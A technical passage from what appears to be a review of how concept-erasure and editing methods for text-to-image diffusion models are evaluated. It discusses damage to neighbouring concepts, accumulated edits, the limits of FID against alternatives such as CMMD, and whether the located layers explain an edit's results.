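EraseBench, by Amara and colleagues, has a more careful selection. A language model and the ImageNet hierarchy supplied groups of related concepts, and the artists came from WikiArt. People then removed any concept that existing generators couldn't draw well. The benchmark covers four kinds of relation:

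- objects that look alike, such as a cat and a tiger
- artists with similar styles, such as Van Gogh and Cézanne
- "subset-superset" relations, such as a goldfish with a guppy or a koi
- things that people often mention together, such as the sun and the moon

The name of the third group is misleading, at least for this example. Guppies and koi are siblings of the target, since they are neither kinds of goldfish nor broader categories that include goldfish.

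Each concept has more than ten prompts, with ten images per prompt. CLIP classifies whether each image contains the concept. The table gives accuracy in percent for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and five edited versions. One of these uses Receler, which trains small add-on modules against adversarial prompts.

| Model | Object removed | Similar objects | Artist removed | Similar artists | Paired concepts |
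|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.5 | 85.0 | 72.3 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 21.1 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 14.5 | 27.4 | 64.6 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 8.7 | 22.8 | 57.5 |

All five methods damaged models' ability to imitate similar artists more than their ability to depict similar objects, although the difference was small for MACE. Receler, for example, lost 20 points on objects and 46 on artists. Style is probably harder to isolate because painters share brushwork and palettes more than a cat and a tiger share a shape. In one example, models with Bosch removed could no longer imitate Altdorfer.

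Accuracy on siblings of the removed concepts also fell, from 92.1% in the unedited model to 66.9% after MACE, 60.1% after AdvUnlearn and 36.7% after Receler.

UCE appears to damage neighboring concepts least, but part of its advantage may again come from a weaker edit, since it left the removed object in 42% of images. The comparison with MACE is fairer for artists, because both methods left the target in about 20% of images. UCE kept 61% accuracy on similar artists, and MACE kept 49%.

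EraseBench has no distant concepts as a control. If an edited model draws fewer tigers after the removal of "cat", the cause could be the resemblance between tigers and cats or a general loss of ability. Amara and colleagues noticed that Receler and MACE often produced images unrelated to the prompt, which is consistent with a general loss. Adding unrelated concepts, such as trucks and teapots, to each test would separate the two explanations.

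A comparison with distant concepts can still go wrong if the measure isn't comparable across concepts. In *GrOCE*, Han, Ge and colleagues (2025) removed Van Gogh's style and checked three other painters using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images and is 0 if they are identical.

| Method | CLIP score with Van Gogh | FID, Picasso | FID, Monet | FID, Caravaggio |
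|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 29.0 | – | – | – |
| Concept Ablation | 28.1 | 76.6 | 61.5 | 75.3 |
| MACE | 26.2 | 69.6 | 60.3 | 65.1 |
| SPEED | 26.1 | 35.6 | 16.9 | 39.8 |
| AdaVD | 24.3 | 6.7 | 2.4 | 6.9 |
| GrOCE | 23.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Damage to neighboring concepts does not depend only on how thoroughly the target is removed. Concept Ablation, a fine-tuning method, barely lowered the score for Van Gogh but changed the other painters most. SPEED removed about as much of Van Gogh as MACE did, with far less change elsewhere.

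Monet, the closest of the three to Van Gogh, changed least under every method that changed anything. This is only weak evidence against the idea that edits damage neighboring concepts most, because FID may be higher for Caravaggio's pictures whichever painter is removed. With SPEED, Caravaggio also had the highest FID after the removal of Picasso (43.7) and of Monet (55.1). FID can rank methods on the same painter, but it is a poor way to rank painters by damage.

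GrOCE deletes words related to the target from the prompt and doesn't change the model. If a prompt contains no such words, the model gets the same input as before and generates the same picture, so GrOCE's zeros provide no information about how to edit weights.

Concepts can also be neighbors because their names share a word, a category that EraseBench doesn't list separately. EmbEdit changes only the stored vectors of the edited words, which can affect other prompts containing those words. When He and colleagues used it to turn "ice cream" into strawberry ice cream, "a bucket of ice" turned reddish as well. The same edit caused a similar error with TIME but not with ReFACT.

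On TIMED, EmbEdit lowered specificity from 88.6% to 77.1%. The whole loss must come from negative prompts that share a word with the edited phrase, because EmbEdit leaves all others untouched. For other methods, TIMED's specificity score combines damage from shared words with damage from ordinary resemblance, and nobody has separated the two.

Arad and colleagues give an example that is harder to classify. After they edited a model to show Joe Biden instead of Donald Trump as the president of the United States, the prompts "a president" and "the president" mostly produced the same images as before. For the few seeds where the unedited model had drawn Trump, the edited model drew an unknown politician. This is a side effect, although few users would object to it.

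For a closed-form edit, an evaluator can find neighbors that may be damaged by multiplying the weight change W − W₀ by the embeddings of thousands of words and seeing which outputs change most. This takes seconds because it requires no images. The evaluator can then generate pictures for the most affected words, some moderately affected ones and some that are barely affected, since a large shift in one layer may not be visible in the picture. Selecting words this way would keep evaluators from choosing neighbors that happen to suit their method.

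### When one profession changes another

The gender edits by Orgad and colleagues show what happens when the neighbors are targets too. They edited 35 professions away from the stereotype, for example by moving "a CEO" toward "a female CEO". For each profession, they searched for the λ that gave about half women on a validation prompt. They then measured the imbalance on five other prompts as

Δ = |F − 50| / 50

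where F is the percentage of women. An even split scores 0, and a single gender scores 1.

Editing one profession at a time reduced the average imbalance from 0.57 to 0.28. The share of women in images of CEOs rose from 4% to 35%, but the edit for teachers overshot, reducing the share of women from 85% to 35%. Editing all the professions together reduced the average imbalance only to 0.48.

Orgad and colleagues attribute the difference to interference, which was strongest between professions with the same stereotype. The joint edit also had to use the same λ for all professions, so interference may explain only part of the difference.

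The formula suggests why shared stereotypes matter. Edits for green dogs and blue roses push outputs in different directions, so their effects on a third concept partly cancel, while edits toward women all push the same way and their effects add up. In the simplest case, with a tiny λ and ten edited professions whose vectors are at right angles, an unedited profession that has a cosine of 0.1 with each of them is pushed as far as the edited ones.

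Whether an edit's effect on other professions counts as damage depends on the professions. Orgad and colleagues present the effect of the "physician" edit on neurologists and surgeons as successful generalization, but they call the effect of the "developer" edit on CEOs debatable. The mechanism is presumably the same in both cases.

UCE is designed to contain the interference by working in rounds. Each round generates images, measures the balance with CLIP and adjusts the professions still off target. A profession that comes within five percentage points of the goal moves to a preserve list, which protects it from later rounds. Gandikota and colleagues also gave TIME a preserve list, which helps show how much the list itself contributes. The last column is a count based on their results for the 36 individual professions.

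| Model | Average imbalance | Professions less balanced than before |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.67 | – |
| TIME | 0.44 | 9 |
| TIME with a preserve list | 0.31 | 6 |
| UCE | 0.22 | 3 |

The list accounts for more than half of UCE's lead over TIME. But some professions that were already balanced became less so, which the averages don't show. Counselors went from 0.06, almost an even split, to 0.74 with TIME and 0.40 with UCE. The list also made some professions worse. Clerks went from 0.10 in the unedited model to 0.40 with TIME and 0.76 with TIME and a list. This looks like what happened to the unlisted concept in the worked example, though a badly tuned edit for clerks could have the same effect.

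All 36 professions were edited, so the experiment doesn't show how the edits affected unedited professions. A debiasing test needs a held-out group, as the artist tests had.

He et al. found the opposite ranking, with an imbalance of 0.31 for TIME and 0.39 for UCE. Their figure for TIME is close to the 0.28 that Orgad et al. report for single edits, so they probably edited one profession at a time, which would remove the interference that UCE is designed to prevent. EmbEdit had an imbalance of 0.12. Its edit to "physician" can't affect images of teachers, but it also can't generalize to related professions such as surgeon.

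### Many edits in one model

Small overlaps add up even when the edits are unrelated, so a concept that no single edit would noticeably affect could change a lot after many edits. Suppose a concept has a cosine of 0.1 with each of 82 edited keys, the keys are at right angles to each other, and the 82 changes are equally large and point in unrelated directions. If λ is very small, the combined shift is about 0.1 × √82, or 0.9 times the size of one complete edit.

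Orgad and colleagues applied 82 TIMED edits at once, with λ = 1,000. The table compares these simultaneous edits with single edits and with He and colleagues' sequential edits. All results are for Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ViT-B/32 as the judge.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, one edit at a time | 88.1% | 69.0% | 68.3% |
| TIME, 82 at once | 89% | 75% | 47% |
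| EmbEdit, one edit at a time | 93.2% | 82.7% | 77.1% |
| EmbEdit, in sequence | 96.6% | 86.4% | 69.9% |
| ReFACT, in sequence | 76.4% | 70.8% | 74.6% |

TIME's 82 edits, applied together, worked as well on their own prompts as single edits did and generalized better, but specificity on neighboring concepts dropped by 21 points. Someone who tested only whether the edits worked would have missed this drop. Some of it may come from conflicts between entries, since one entry's negative prompt can be close to another entry's target.

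Applying TIME's edits one after another is much worse. In tests by He and colleagues, both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SD-XL ended up producing only noise. The tests used the default λ for single edits on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and λ = 50 on SD-XL, far below the 1,000 that Orgad and colleagues chose for their joint edit. A larger λ might have delayed the collapse, but edits made one by one can still move the weights far from their original values, as in the step-by-step removal of couches.

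ReFACT holds up better. Arad and colleagues made 90 edits in sequence, in three different orders, and took measurements after every ten. They reported only a slight drop in the scores. Individual edits could still fade. One that turned carnations into foxgloves weakened after 20 edits, while those that introduced a new British monarch and blue daffodils persisted.

The results from He and colleagues are less favorable, but on TIMED the loss is mainly in efficacy. It was 76%, compared with the 98% that Arad and colleagues measured for single edits with a different CLIP model. Specificity was 14 points below the unedited model's after sequential edits and 16.5 points below in the single-edit test, so editing in sequence seems to have caused no extra damage to neighboring concepts. On RoAD it did cause extra damage, with specificity falling 17 points after sequential edits and 4 points after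 single edits.

He et al. describe EmbEdit as robust when edits are applied in sequence. This is true of its efficacy, but its specificity fell by 7 points on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and by 11 points on SD-XL (from 87.7% to 76.9%). ReFACT kept 90.6% specificity on SD-XL, but its efficacy was only 51%, which means many of its edits had little effect on anything.

In a separate test with 5 to 70 EmbEdit edits, specificity stayed between 61% and 66%, with no downward trend. This is encouraging, but the paper's claim that the method scales easily to thousands of edits covers far more edits than were tested.

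There is almost no evidence about how DiffQuickFix affects neighboring concepts when it removes many concepts at once. Basu and colleagues removed ten concepts together and found CLIP scores similar to those for single removals. But these ten had served as each other's neighbors, so none remained to test for damage. The team also removed 50 artists at once, and again reported only how well the removal worked.

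EMCID's low specificity on CAKE came from the edits of a single entry, so much of its damage to neighbors occurred before any accumulation.

Removing a few more concepts after the first may do little further damage to neighbors. Han and colleagues removed Snoopy, then Snoopy and Mickey Mouse, then those two and SpongeBob, and measured how much Pikachu changed. The FID was 24.5, 28.7 and 25.7 with SPEED and stayed at about 92 with MACE, so the first removal did nearly all the damage in both cases.

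Gandikota and colleagues removed the most artists' styles, up to 1,000. They noticed changes in held-out styles after about 300 removals, and at 1,000 the model began to lose artistic nuance. On ordinary MS-COCO captions, the average LPIPS rose from 0.05 after one removal to 0.13 after 10 and 0.30 after 100. The CLIP score stayed close to the original 31.3 up to 50 removals, then fell to 30.1 at 100 and 21.1 at 500.

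They conclude that a model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general abilities, but the shrinking list of artists they preserved could also explain the collapse. Whenever they removed n artists, they preserved the remaining 1,000 − n, so the list had 500 names at 500 removals and none at 1,000. Keeping the same 500 artists on the list while removing more and more of the others would show whether the removals or the shorter list caused the collapse.

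## Image quality and unrelated prompts

An edit can leave every neighboring concept unchanged and still make all of the model's images slightly worse, or make the model less able to draw two objects in one image. Researchers usually check for such damage by generating images from MS-COCO captions, which mostly describe everyday scenes. They then report the average CLIP score and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which normally compares the generated images with real photographs. *Erasing with Precision* lists the metrics used in earlier papers, with FID for ESD, UCE, MACE and EMCID, but only a CLIP score for DiffQuickFix.

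### What FID compares

To compute FID, a program passes every image through Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier like ResNet-50, and records 2,048 numbers from one of its last layers. It then calculates the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these numbers, once for the photographs and once for the generated images:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula gives the squared distance between two normal distributions with these means and covariances. A lower FID is better.

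FID compares two sets of images as a whole rather than pair by pair. If an edited model swapped its images for two captions, drawing the kitchen for the train caption and the train for the kitchen caption, the FID would stay the same, and only the CLIP score could reveal the error.

Orgad and colleagues report that TIME slightly improved FID, from 12.67 to 12.10, but lowered the CLIP score from 31.24 to 30.88. They conclude that the edits did not affect overall quality. In the same experiment, however, specificity fell from 90% to 68%.

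Part of the explanation is that a single FID covers images from many models. They generated 30,000 images with 104 separately edited models, using 289 captions for each model except one, which had 233, and computed the FID on all the images together. A model that an edit had completely ruined would supply less than 1% of them.

A one-dimensional example shows how little that can matter. With a single feature, the formula becomes

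FID = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature has a standard deviation of 1 in both sets.

| Change to the generated images | Distance |
|---|---|
| All shift by 1 standard deviation | 1 |
| 1% shift by 1 standard deviation | 0.00012 |
| All shift by 5 standard deviations | 25 |
| 1% shift by 5 standard deviations | 0.016 |

In the second row, the mean moves by only 0.01, which contributes 0.0001 after squaring, and the slightly wider spread adds the rest. Even severe damage to one image in a hundred barely changes the total.

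Testing each edited model on all 30,000 captions would remove the problem of pooling, but a narrow side effect, such as worse images of wolves, would still affect few images because most captions describe unrelated subjects such as kitchens, buses and tennis players. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) says that in removal tests generally, most MS-COCO concepts have little to do with the target, so the check mainly shows whether the model is still usable.

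FID detects widespread failures. When Arad and colleagues applied TIME to RoAD, some of the edited models produced incoherent images, and FID rose to 17.56. Their ReFACT edits stayed close to the unedited model.

| Model | Test set | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 12.67 | 26.50 |
| TIME | TIMED | 12.10 | 26.12 |
| TIME | RoAD | 17.56 | 26.42 |
| ReFACT | TIMED | 12.48 | 26.44 |
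| ReFACT | RoAD | 12.47 | 26.48 |

By FID, TIME did its damage on RoAD, but its CLIP score fell almost five times as much on TIMED. A collapse does show up in the average CLIP score. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), SAeUron removed every target, but the average CLIP score dropped from 25.75 to 14.07.

### Photographs or the unedited model as the reference

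Real photographs are an imperfect reference for measuring how much an edit changed a model, because the unedited model's images already differed from them. Moon and colleagues therefore also computed FID-SD, the distance between the edited model's images and the unedited model's, over 30,000 MS-COCO captions.

| Method | FID against photographs | FID-SD |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 13.20 | 0 |
| UCE | 13.78 | 3.38 |
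| ESD | 14.17 | 4.48 |
| SLD | 16.20 | 4.48 |
| MACE | 13.31 | 4.56 |

MACE and SLD (which steers the generator away from a concept without changing its weights) produced images that were about equally far from the unedited model's. SLD's images also moved away from the photographs, but MACE's barely did, so a comparison with photographs alone makes MACE seem to have changed almost nothing.

FID can improve even when an edit damages the model, at least when the edit removes a celebrity. After MACE removed one, FID averaged 12.98, better than the unedited model's 13.20. But on the same captions, the average score from ImageReward, a model that predicts how much people would like an image for a given prompt, fell from 0.172 to 0.010. The share of related concepts that the text-to-image model could still draw fell from 48% to 24%.

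The unedited model has an FID-SD of 0 because its own images are the reference. Moon and colleagues don't report the score for a second batch from the same model with new seeds, so some of the three to five points could be harmless variation between seeds.

Measuring FID against the unedited model is becoming more common. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) does this on three sets of prompts: concepts to remove, concepts to keep and 1,000 MS-COCO captions. The separate sets distinguish wanted from unwanted change, though 1,000 images are very few for FID.

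### Sample size, old features and human judgment

FID estimates a covariance matrix with about four million entries, and using too few images always inflates the score. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) compared random subsets of real ImageNet photographs with the full collection, treating each subset as the output of a perfect generator. The FID was 4.13 with 10,000 photographs, 1.37 with 30,000 and 0.85 with 50,000. Multiplying each score by its number of images gives roughly 41,000 to 42,500, so the error here is roughly inversely proportional to sample size.

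The number of captions used to compute FID can change whether an edit appears to damage image quality. In *Differential Vector Erasure*, the same unedited model has an FID of 115.27 on 480 MS-COCO captions and 21.32 on 10,000. The paper also reports six results after removals, from two methods and three targets. Four of the six had a better FID than the unedited model on 480 captions, but none did on 10,000. The paper correctly points out that its own method has the better FID at both sizes, but the comparison with the unedited model is the one that shows whether a removal did any damage.

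Using the same number of images for every model doesn't fully remove the error in FID comparisons. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the size of the error depends on the model, so one model can score better merely because its error is smaller. They proposed computing FID at several sample sizes and extrapolating to an infinite one. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) reports that the problem persists in practice.

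A larger sample doesn't fix the weaknesses of the Inception-v3 features that FID uses. The network learned from about a million photographs, each with one prominent object, and Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking FID* that this makes its features a poor basis for judging text-to-image models. They ran the generator Muse once in full and once with fewer refinement steps, which made the pictures worse. Three raters compared the results for each of 1,633 prompts, and the full version won 92.5% of the comparisons. Yet the version with fewer steps had the better FID, 18.42 against 21.40 (lower is better).

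In another test, substituting random codes for a fifth of those Muse uses to represent an image made the pictures visibly worse, but FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02. TIME's drop in FID from 12.67 to 12.10 is therefore no evidence that editing improved the pictures, or even that it didn't make them worse.

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023), the largest comparison with human judgment, also found that FID can disagree with people. More than 1,000 participants gave 207,000 answers about whether an image was real or came from one of 41 generators. Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four image collections, yet FID often ranked an older type of generator above them. On pictures of faces, the regions that most influenced Inception usually weren't part of the face. Each of the 41 generators was trained on a single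 image collection, so the findings apply to edited versions of Stable Diffusion only by analogy.

FID also compares only the means and covariances of Inception features. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started from random noise and adjusted 512 images until their features had nearly the right mean and covariance. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 scored by 512 real photographs. No edit would produce such images by accident, but the experiment shows that a good FID does not guarantee realistic images.

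### Replacements for FID

*Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) introduced an early alternative to FID, the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which does not assume normal distributions but still uses Inception features. In the Muse experiment, KID gave the same wrong result as FID, which suggests that the features are a large part of the problem.

Jayasumana and colleagues changed both parts. Their measure, CMMD, uses CLIP's image vectors and asks whether images from the same set are more alike than images from different sets:

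CMMD = 1000 × (E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y))

Here x and x′ are random images from one set, y and y′ are random images from the other, and E is the average over these draws. The function k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²), with σ = 10, is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 for very different ones. CMMD matched the raters' judgment of Muse (0.721 for the full version and 0.951 for the shortened one) and rose to 1.190 when random codes damaged the pictures. It was also steady with small samples, whereas FID needed more than 20,000 images.

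CMMD doesn't solve the pooling problem, however. If a share ε of the images comes from a damaged model and the rest are unchanged, the pooled score is ε² times the score the damaged model would get alone. With one ruined model among 104, the pooled score is about 1/10,800 of that model's own score. Orgad and colleagues would therefore have learned little about individual edits by switching from FID to CMMD.

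*Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) scores each edited model separately. It generates images for 5,000 MS-COCO captions with the edited and unedited models, computes CMMD between the two sets, and then averages the scores over the removed concepts. It does the same for other concepts of the same kind as the removed one, with 25 images per concept.

A measure without CLIP would be more independent of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Stein and colleagues recommend keeping the Fréchet distance but taking the features from DINOv2, a network that learned from images without labels. With these features, the scores agreed with their human results. But which measure is more independent depends on the generator. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) tests a generator built on DINOv2 features and treats CMMD as the more independent measure for it. The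 two measures favored different methods in one of the paper's nine comparisons, and that comparison involved this generator.

A single distance also doesn't show whether an edit lowered image quality or made the images repetitive. Vashist and colleagues propose two measures, which they call Chamfer distances. Fidelity is the average distance from each generated image to the nearest real one, and coverage is the average distance from each real image to the nearest generated one. To evaluate an edit, one could use the unedited model's images in place of the real ones.

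Fidelity is better than FID or CMMD for finding narrow damage because it averages over individual images. If an edit ruins 1% of the images, fidelity changes by 1% of the amount it would change if every image were ruined, while FID and CMMD change by only 0.01%. An evaluator can also inspect the images with the largest distances. Coverage depends on sample size. For real photographs, it fell from 10.57 with 10,000 images to 9.56 with 50,000, while fidelity stayed at 10.6.

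### Same prompt, same seed

Comparing images in pairs avoids the problem of pooling. The evaluator keeps the prompt and seed fixed and measures how much the edit changed each image, usually with LPIPS.

LPIPS compares image features position by position, so a harmless change of layout raises the score. *Move Anything with Layered Scene Diffusion* (2024) avoids this by cutting an object out of both images and pasting it in the same place on a white background before computing LPIPS. This helps when there is one clear object, but much less for a street scene or a painter's style.

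Edited models often change an image's layout. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* shows pairs of images generated from the same seed in which the target is gone but other details of the scene also differ. The first denoising steps largely determine the composition, so even a tiny change to a key or value during those steps can change the layout.

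Comparing whole-image CLIP vectors is less sensitive to position than LPIPS, but it can miss small defects. Both measures give good scores to edits that do nothing. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) changed a generator's internal features at an early, middle or late stage of denoising, and LPIPS was lowest, at 0.114, for a stage where the change seldom worked. For the same reason, *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares image similarity mainly among methods that reduce bias.

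Comparing pictures from two seeds of the unedited model would give a useful scale for LPIPS, as it would in a test with human raters. If pictures with different seeds have an average LPIPS of, say, 0.7, then 0.1 after an edit means that most of each picture stayed the same, and 0.6 means that the edit changed the pictures almost as much as a new seed would. The average of 0.30 after UCE removed 100 artists is hard to interpret without this baseline. The evaluator should also look at the pairs with the largest distances, since a few ruined pictures may barely change the average.

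### Counting, position and combining objects

All these measures assess whether the pictures look different or worse. A more direct test is to check whether the edited model can still do things unrelated to the target. In *Erasure or Erosion?* (2026), Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues used 16 methods, one of them in two versions, to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then ran the edited models on two benchmarks, leaving out any prompt that mentioned the target.

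According to *CoBind* (2026), GenEval uses short, standardized prompts and checks the images with object detectors and attribute classifiers, while T2I-CompBench++ combines attributes and relations more freely and scores the images with several kinds of judge. The table shows selected results. ADV appears to be the method other papers call AdvUnlearn.

| Model | Nudity removed | FID | T2I-CompBench++ average | GenEval, two objects | GenEval, counting |
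|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0% | 17.87 | 0.321 | 35.1% | 28.1% |
| SPM | 59.0% | 18.04 | 0.322 | 32.3% | 30.9% |
| UCE | 93.5% | 18.24 | 0.324 | 26.8% | 28.8% |
| ESD | 93.0% | 17.96 | 0.287 | 24.0% | 20.9% |
| MACE | 89.5% | 18.82 | 0.267 | 24.2% | 23.1% |
| ADV | 100% | 18.48 | 0.203 | 19.9% | 25.9% |
| SalUn | 100% | 22.97 | 0.166 | 3.5% | 9.7% |
| EraseDiff | 100% | 73.11 | 0.052 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

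ESD's FID is within 0.1 of the unedited model's, but the edited model drew two requested objects together about a third less often and the right number of objects about a quarter less often. ADV and one version of a method called ResAlign have almost the same FID (18.48 and 18.49), but on T2I-CompBench++ ADV scored 37% below the original model and ResAlign 3% below. Only the three worst of the 17 models had an FID more than 1.3 points from the original's. The other 14 had T2I-CompBench++ averages ranging from 1% above the original's to 37% below it.

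As with neighboring concepts, stronger removal often came with greater losses, but not always. UCE and ESD removed nudity equally often, and UCE kept its full T2I-CompBench++ average and its ability to count. It still had trouble with prompts for two objects, which the average doesn't show.

Some of the individual scores are unreliable. The unedited model put objects in the requested position in only 3.3% of GenEval images. The published changes are all multiples of one thirteenth, which suggests 13 correct images out of 400, so a reported loss of 38.5% would be only five images. The counting scores are consistent with a sample of 320 images, in which ESD's total fell from 90 correct to 67, a drop only slightly larger than chance could explain. The drop on two objects, from 139 to 95 correct out of 396, is much stronger evidence of a real loss.

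The benchmarks can also give different results for the same ability. ADV lost 8% on both counting and color in GenEval, but 50% on counting and 52% on color in T2I-CompBench++. This may be because the model can handle short prompts but fails on longer ones, or because the judges differ. Reporting only GenEval would make ADV's losses look much smaller than reporting only T2I-CompBench++.

All 17 models had a broad concept removed, and nobody has published the same tests for TIME, ReFACT or DiffQuickFix. Editing a model to make roses blue probably harms counting less than removing nudity does, but a small change in FID can't confirm this.

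Diversity has received less attention. Komaei Koma and colleagues noticed that SalUn and another method, Scissorhands, repeatedly produced the same backgrounds, such as brick walls, but they didn't measure how often. An evaluator could generate 20 images per prompt and compare the average distance between them before and after the edit. ZID, Chen's alternative to FID, also indicates whether a set of images varies too little or too much. It correctly detected a loss of variety in two unedited generators at settings known to cause such a loss.

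Even the newest collection of tests doesn't measure text rendering. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that applies nine measures to 12 removal methods. For quality, it uses FID and CLIP score on MS-COCO, along with TIFA, which is based on questions about what the image contains. None of the three specifically checks whether a sign has the right letters. Adding such a test wouldn't help much at present, because the library's methods run on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which rarely spells a word correctly even before an edit. As with position, the score would start near zero and have almost no room to fall.

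## Whether the located site explains the result

Suppose an editor changes two located cross-attention layers, and the model stops reproducing Van Gogh's style but still generates a convincing Monet. The same edit to two other layers might have worked just as well, so crediting the location requires a comparison that rules this out.

### Controls for the location

The editor can apply the same edit to other sites, to all sites at once, and to random sites of the same size as the located one. Editing all sites shows whether restricting the edit helps, but not whether the location matters, because changing fewer weights may do less damage wherever they are. Comparing the located site with random sites of the same size tests whether the location matters, because the number of changed weights stays the same.

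Every comparison also has to hold efficacy fixed, because a weak edit can score high on specificity just by changing little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an edit to the located layers has an efficacy of 90% and a specificity of 80%, while the same edit elsewhere scores 40% and 90%. Lowering the penalty λ for the edit elsewhere until its efficacy also reaches 90% makes the comparison fair. If its specificity then drops to 65%, the located layers are better, but if it drops only to 80%, the location made no difference. Ideally generalization should match too, since an edit can work on its own prompt but barely affect related prompts.

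In Stable Diffusion 1.5, an evaluator can test every pair of adjacent cross-attention layers instead of sampling sites at random, because the model's 16 such layers form only 15 pairs. With 20 TIMED entries, this requires 79,200 images, which would take just under a week on one graphics card at the speed Gu and colleagues measured, plus some time to tune λ. If location had no effect, the located pair would still be the most specific one time in 15, so the test should cover several concepts.

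In the formula for closed-form edits, how far a neighbor moves relative to the target depends on how much their embeddings overlap. All of Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers receive the same embeddings, so choosing a different layer can't make Monet's embedding overlap less with Van Gogh's. The layer can still affect what changes in the picture. If one layer mostly controls style and another mostly controls shape, editing the style layer should leave the shape of a house unchanged.

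A good location may protect the target's other properties more than it protects other concepts, so a test that uses only neighboring concepts could miss the main benefit. Later layers could still respond unevenly to the same shift. In the text encoder, by contrast, each layer receives a different vector, and the overlap between target and neighbor can vary from layer to layer.

### Located layers against the others

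Basu and colleagues applied DiffQuickFix to each of the text encoder's 12 self-attention layers, numbered 0 to 11. Editing layer 0, which causal tracing had picked out, lowered the average CLIP score between the generated images and the old concept across styles, objects and facts. Editing any of the other 11 layers left the score high, and the example images looked much like the unedited model's. This is good evidence that layer 0 is special for this kind of edit.

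The tests on surrounding concepts are not evidence that choosing layer 0 makes the edit more specific. The researchers ran these tests only after editing layer 0. They would have learned little by running them after the failed edits, since an edit that does nothing leaves surrounding concepts such as Monet intact.

The failures could also occur simply because the same λ gives a weaker edit in layers where the input vector k is shorter. The paper doesn't mention tuning λ for each layer. Repeating the comparison with λ close to zero would show whether the edit can work in layers 1 to 11.

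The published comparison between LocoEdit and editing all layers consists of example pictures. In the cases Basu and colleagues show, updating every cross-attention layer gave the wrong object or fact, while updating the located layers gave the right one. But TIME edits all 16 layers and has an efficacy of 88% on TIMED, so editing every layer can work. LocoEdit used λ = 0.01, which is also the lowest value at which Orgad and colleagues found their version of the formula numerically stable. That value may suit editing two layers but be too low for editing all of them.

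In the LocoGen experiments, the researchers gave the plain prompt to between one and nine consecutive layers, starting at layer 8. For Van Gogh's style, the CLIP score hardly fell after the second layer. More layers therefore brought little extra removal, but the score doesn't measure whether they did extra harm.

LocoEdit and DiffQuickFix also allow a rough comparison of two sites, because both are closed-form edits to the last subject token. They removed styles about equally well, and LocoEdit did less harm on the generic prompts, which favors its site in the U-Net. For objects, the difference in harm was small and LocoEdit removed the objects slightly less well, so that result is not evidence for either site.

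### Specificity layer by layer

Arad and colleagues come closest to the right test in an appendix on tuning ReFACT. They edited the MLP in each of 11 text-encoder layers and scored all three measures on the tuning entries (eight for TIMED and ten for RoAD). The table gives the scores as percentages.

| Layer | TIMED efficacy | TIMED generalization | TIMED specificity | RoAD generalization | RoAD specificity |
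|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.5 | 68.3 | 88.4 | 85.8 | 93.5 |
| 1 | 91.0 | 71.8 | 80.7 | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| 2 | 92.0 | 75.5 | 87.0 | 83.8 | 94.3 |
| 3 | 95.5 | 73.0 | 85.3 | 88.2 | 93.1 |
| 4 | 91.5 | 68.4 | 87.6 | 83.8 | 94.2 |
| 5 | 93.0 | 70.8 | 89.2 | 83.2 | 92.7 |
| 6 | 93.0 | 69.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 | 90.0 |
| 7 | 94.0 | 71.7 | 87.0 | 97.0 | 94.0 |
| 8 | 94.0 | 80.7 | 80.3 | 94.1 | 90.6 |
| 9 | 94.5 | 77.1 | 86.6 | 91.9 | 95.2 |
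| 10 | 99.0 | 80.1 | 83.2 | 90.6 | 96.2 |

The edit works at every layer, with efficacy of at least 99.6% on RoAD, so the layers are nearly matched on RoAD efficacy without any tuning. Specificity varies across layers by nine points on TIMED and six on RoAD.

Some of that variation comes from the usual trade-off between generalization and specificity. On TIMED, layers that generalize better tend to be less specific (correlation −0.64). Layers 1 and 7 allow a fairer comparison because both generalize to about 72% of images. Layer 7 is six points more specific, as one would expect if location matters. But layers 0, 4, 5 and 6 also generalize about equally well, and they differ in specificity by less than two points.

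Eight entries provide only 40 negative prompts, so two or three prompts could account for a gap of six points. Specificity scores on the two test sets are also only weakly correlated across layers (0.16), so these results give little reason to think that any one layer is generally safer to edit.

The best layer may depend on what the edit changes. Arad and colleagues used ReFACT to add six emotions, such as anger and surprise, to pictures of doctors, with 50 images per emotion. Edits to the lower layers changed the expressions more, whereas layers 7 and 9 had scored best for most other edits. They also tried different layers to edit one facial feature without altering the rest of the face, but this helped only slightly or not at all. TIME, which edits cross-attention, preserved faces better than ReFACT did.

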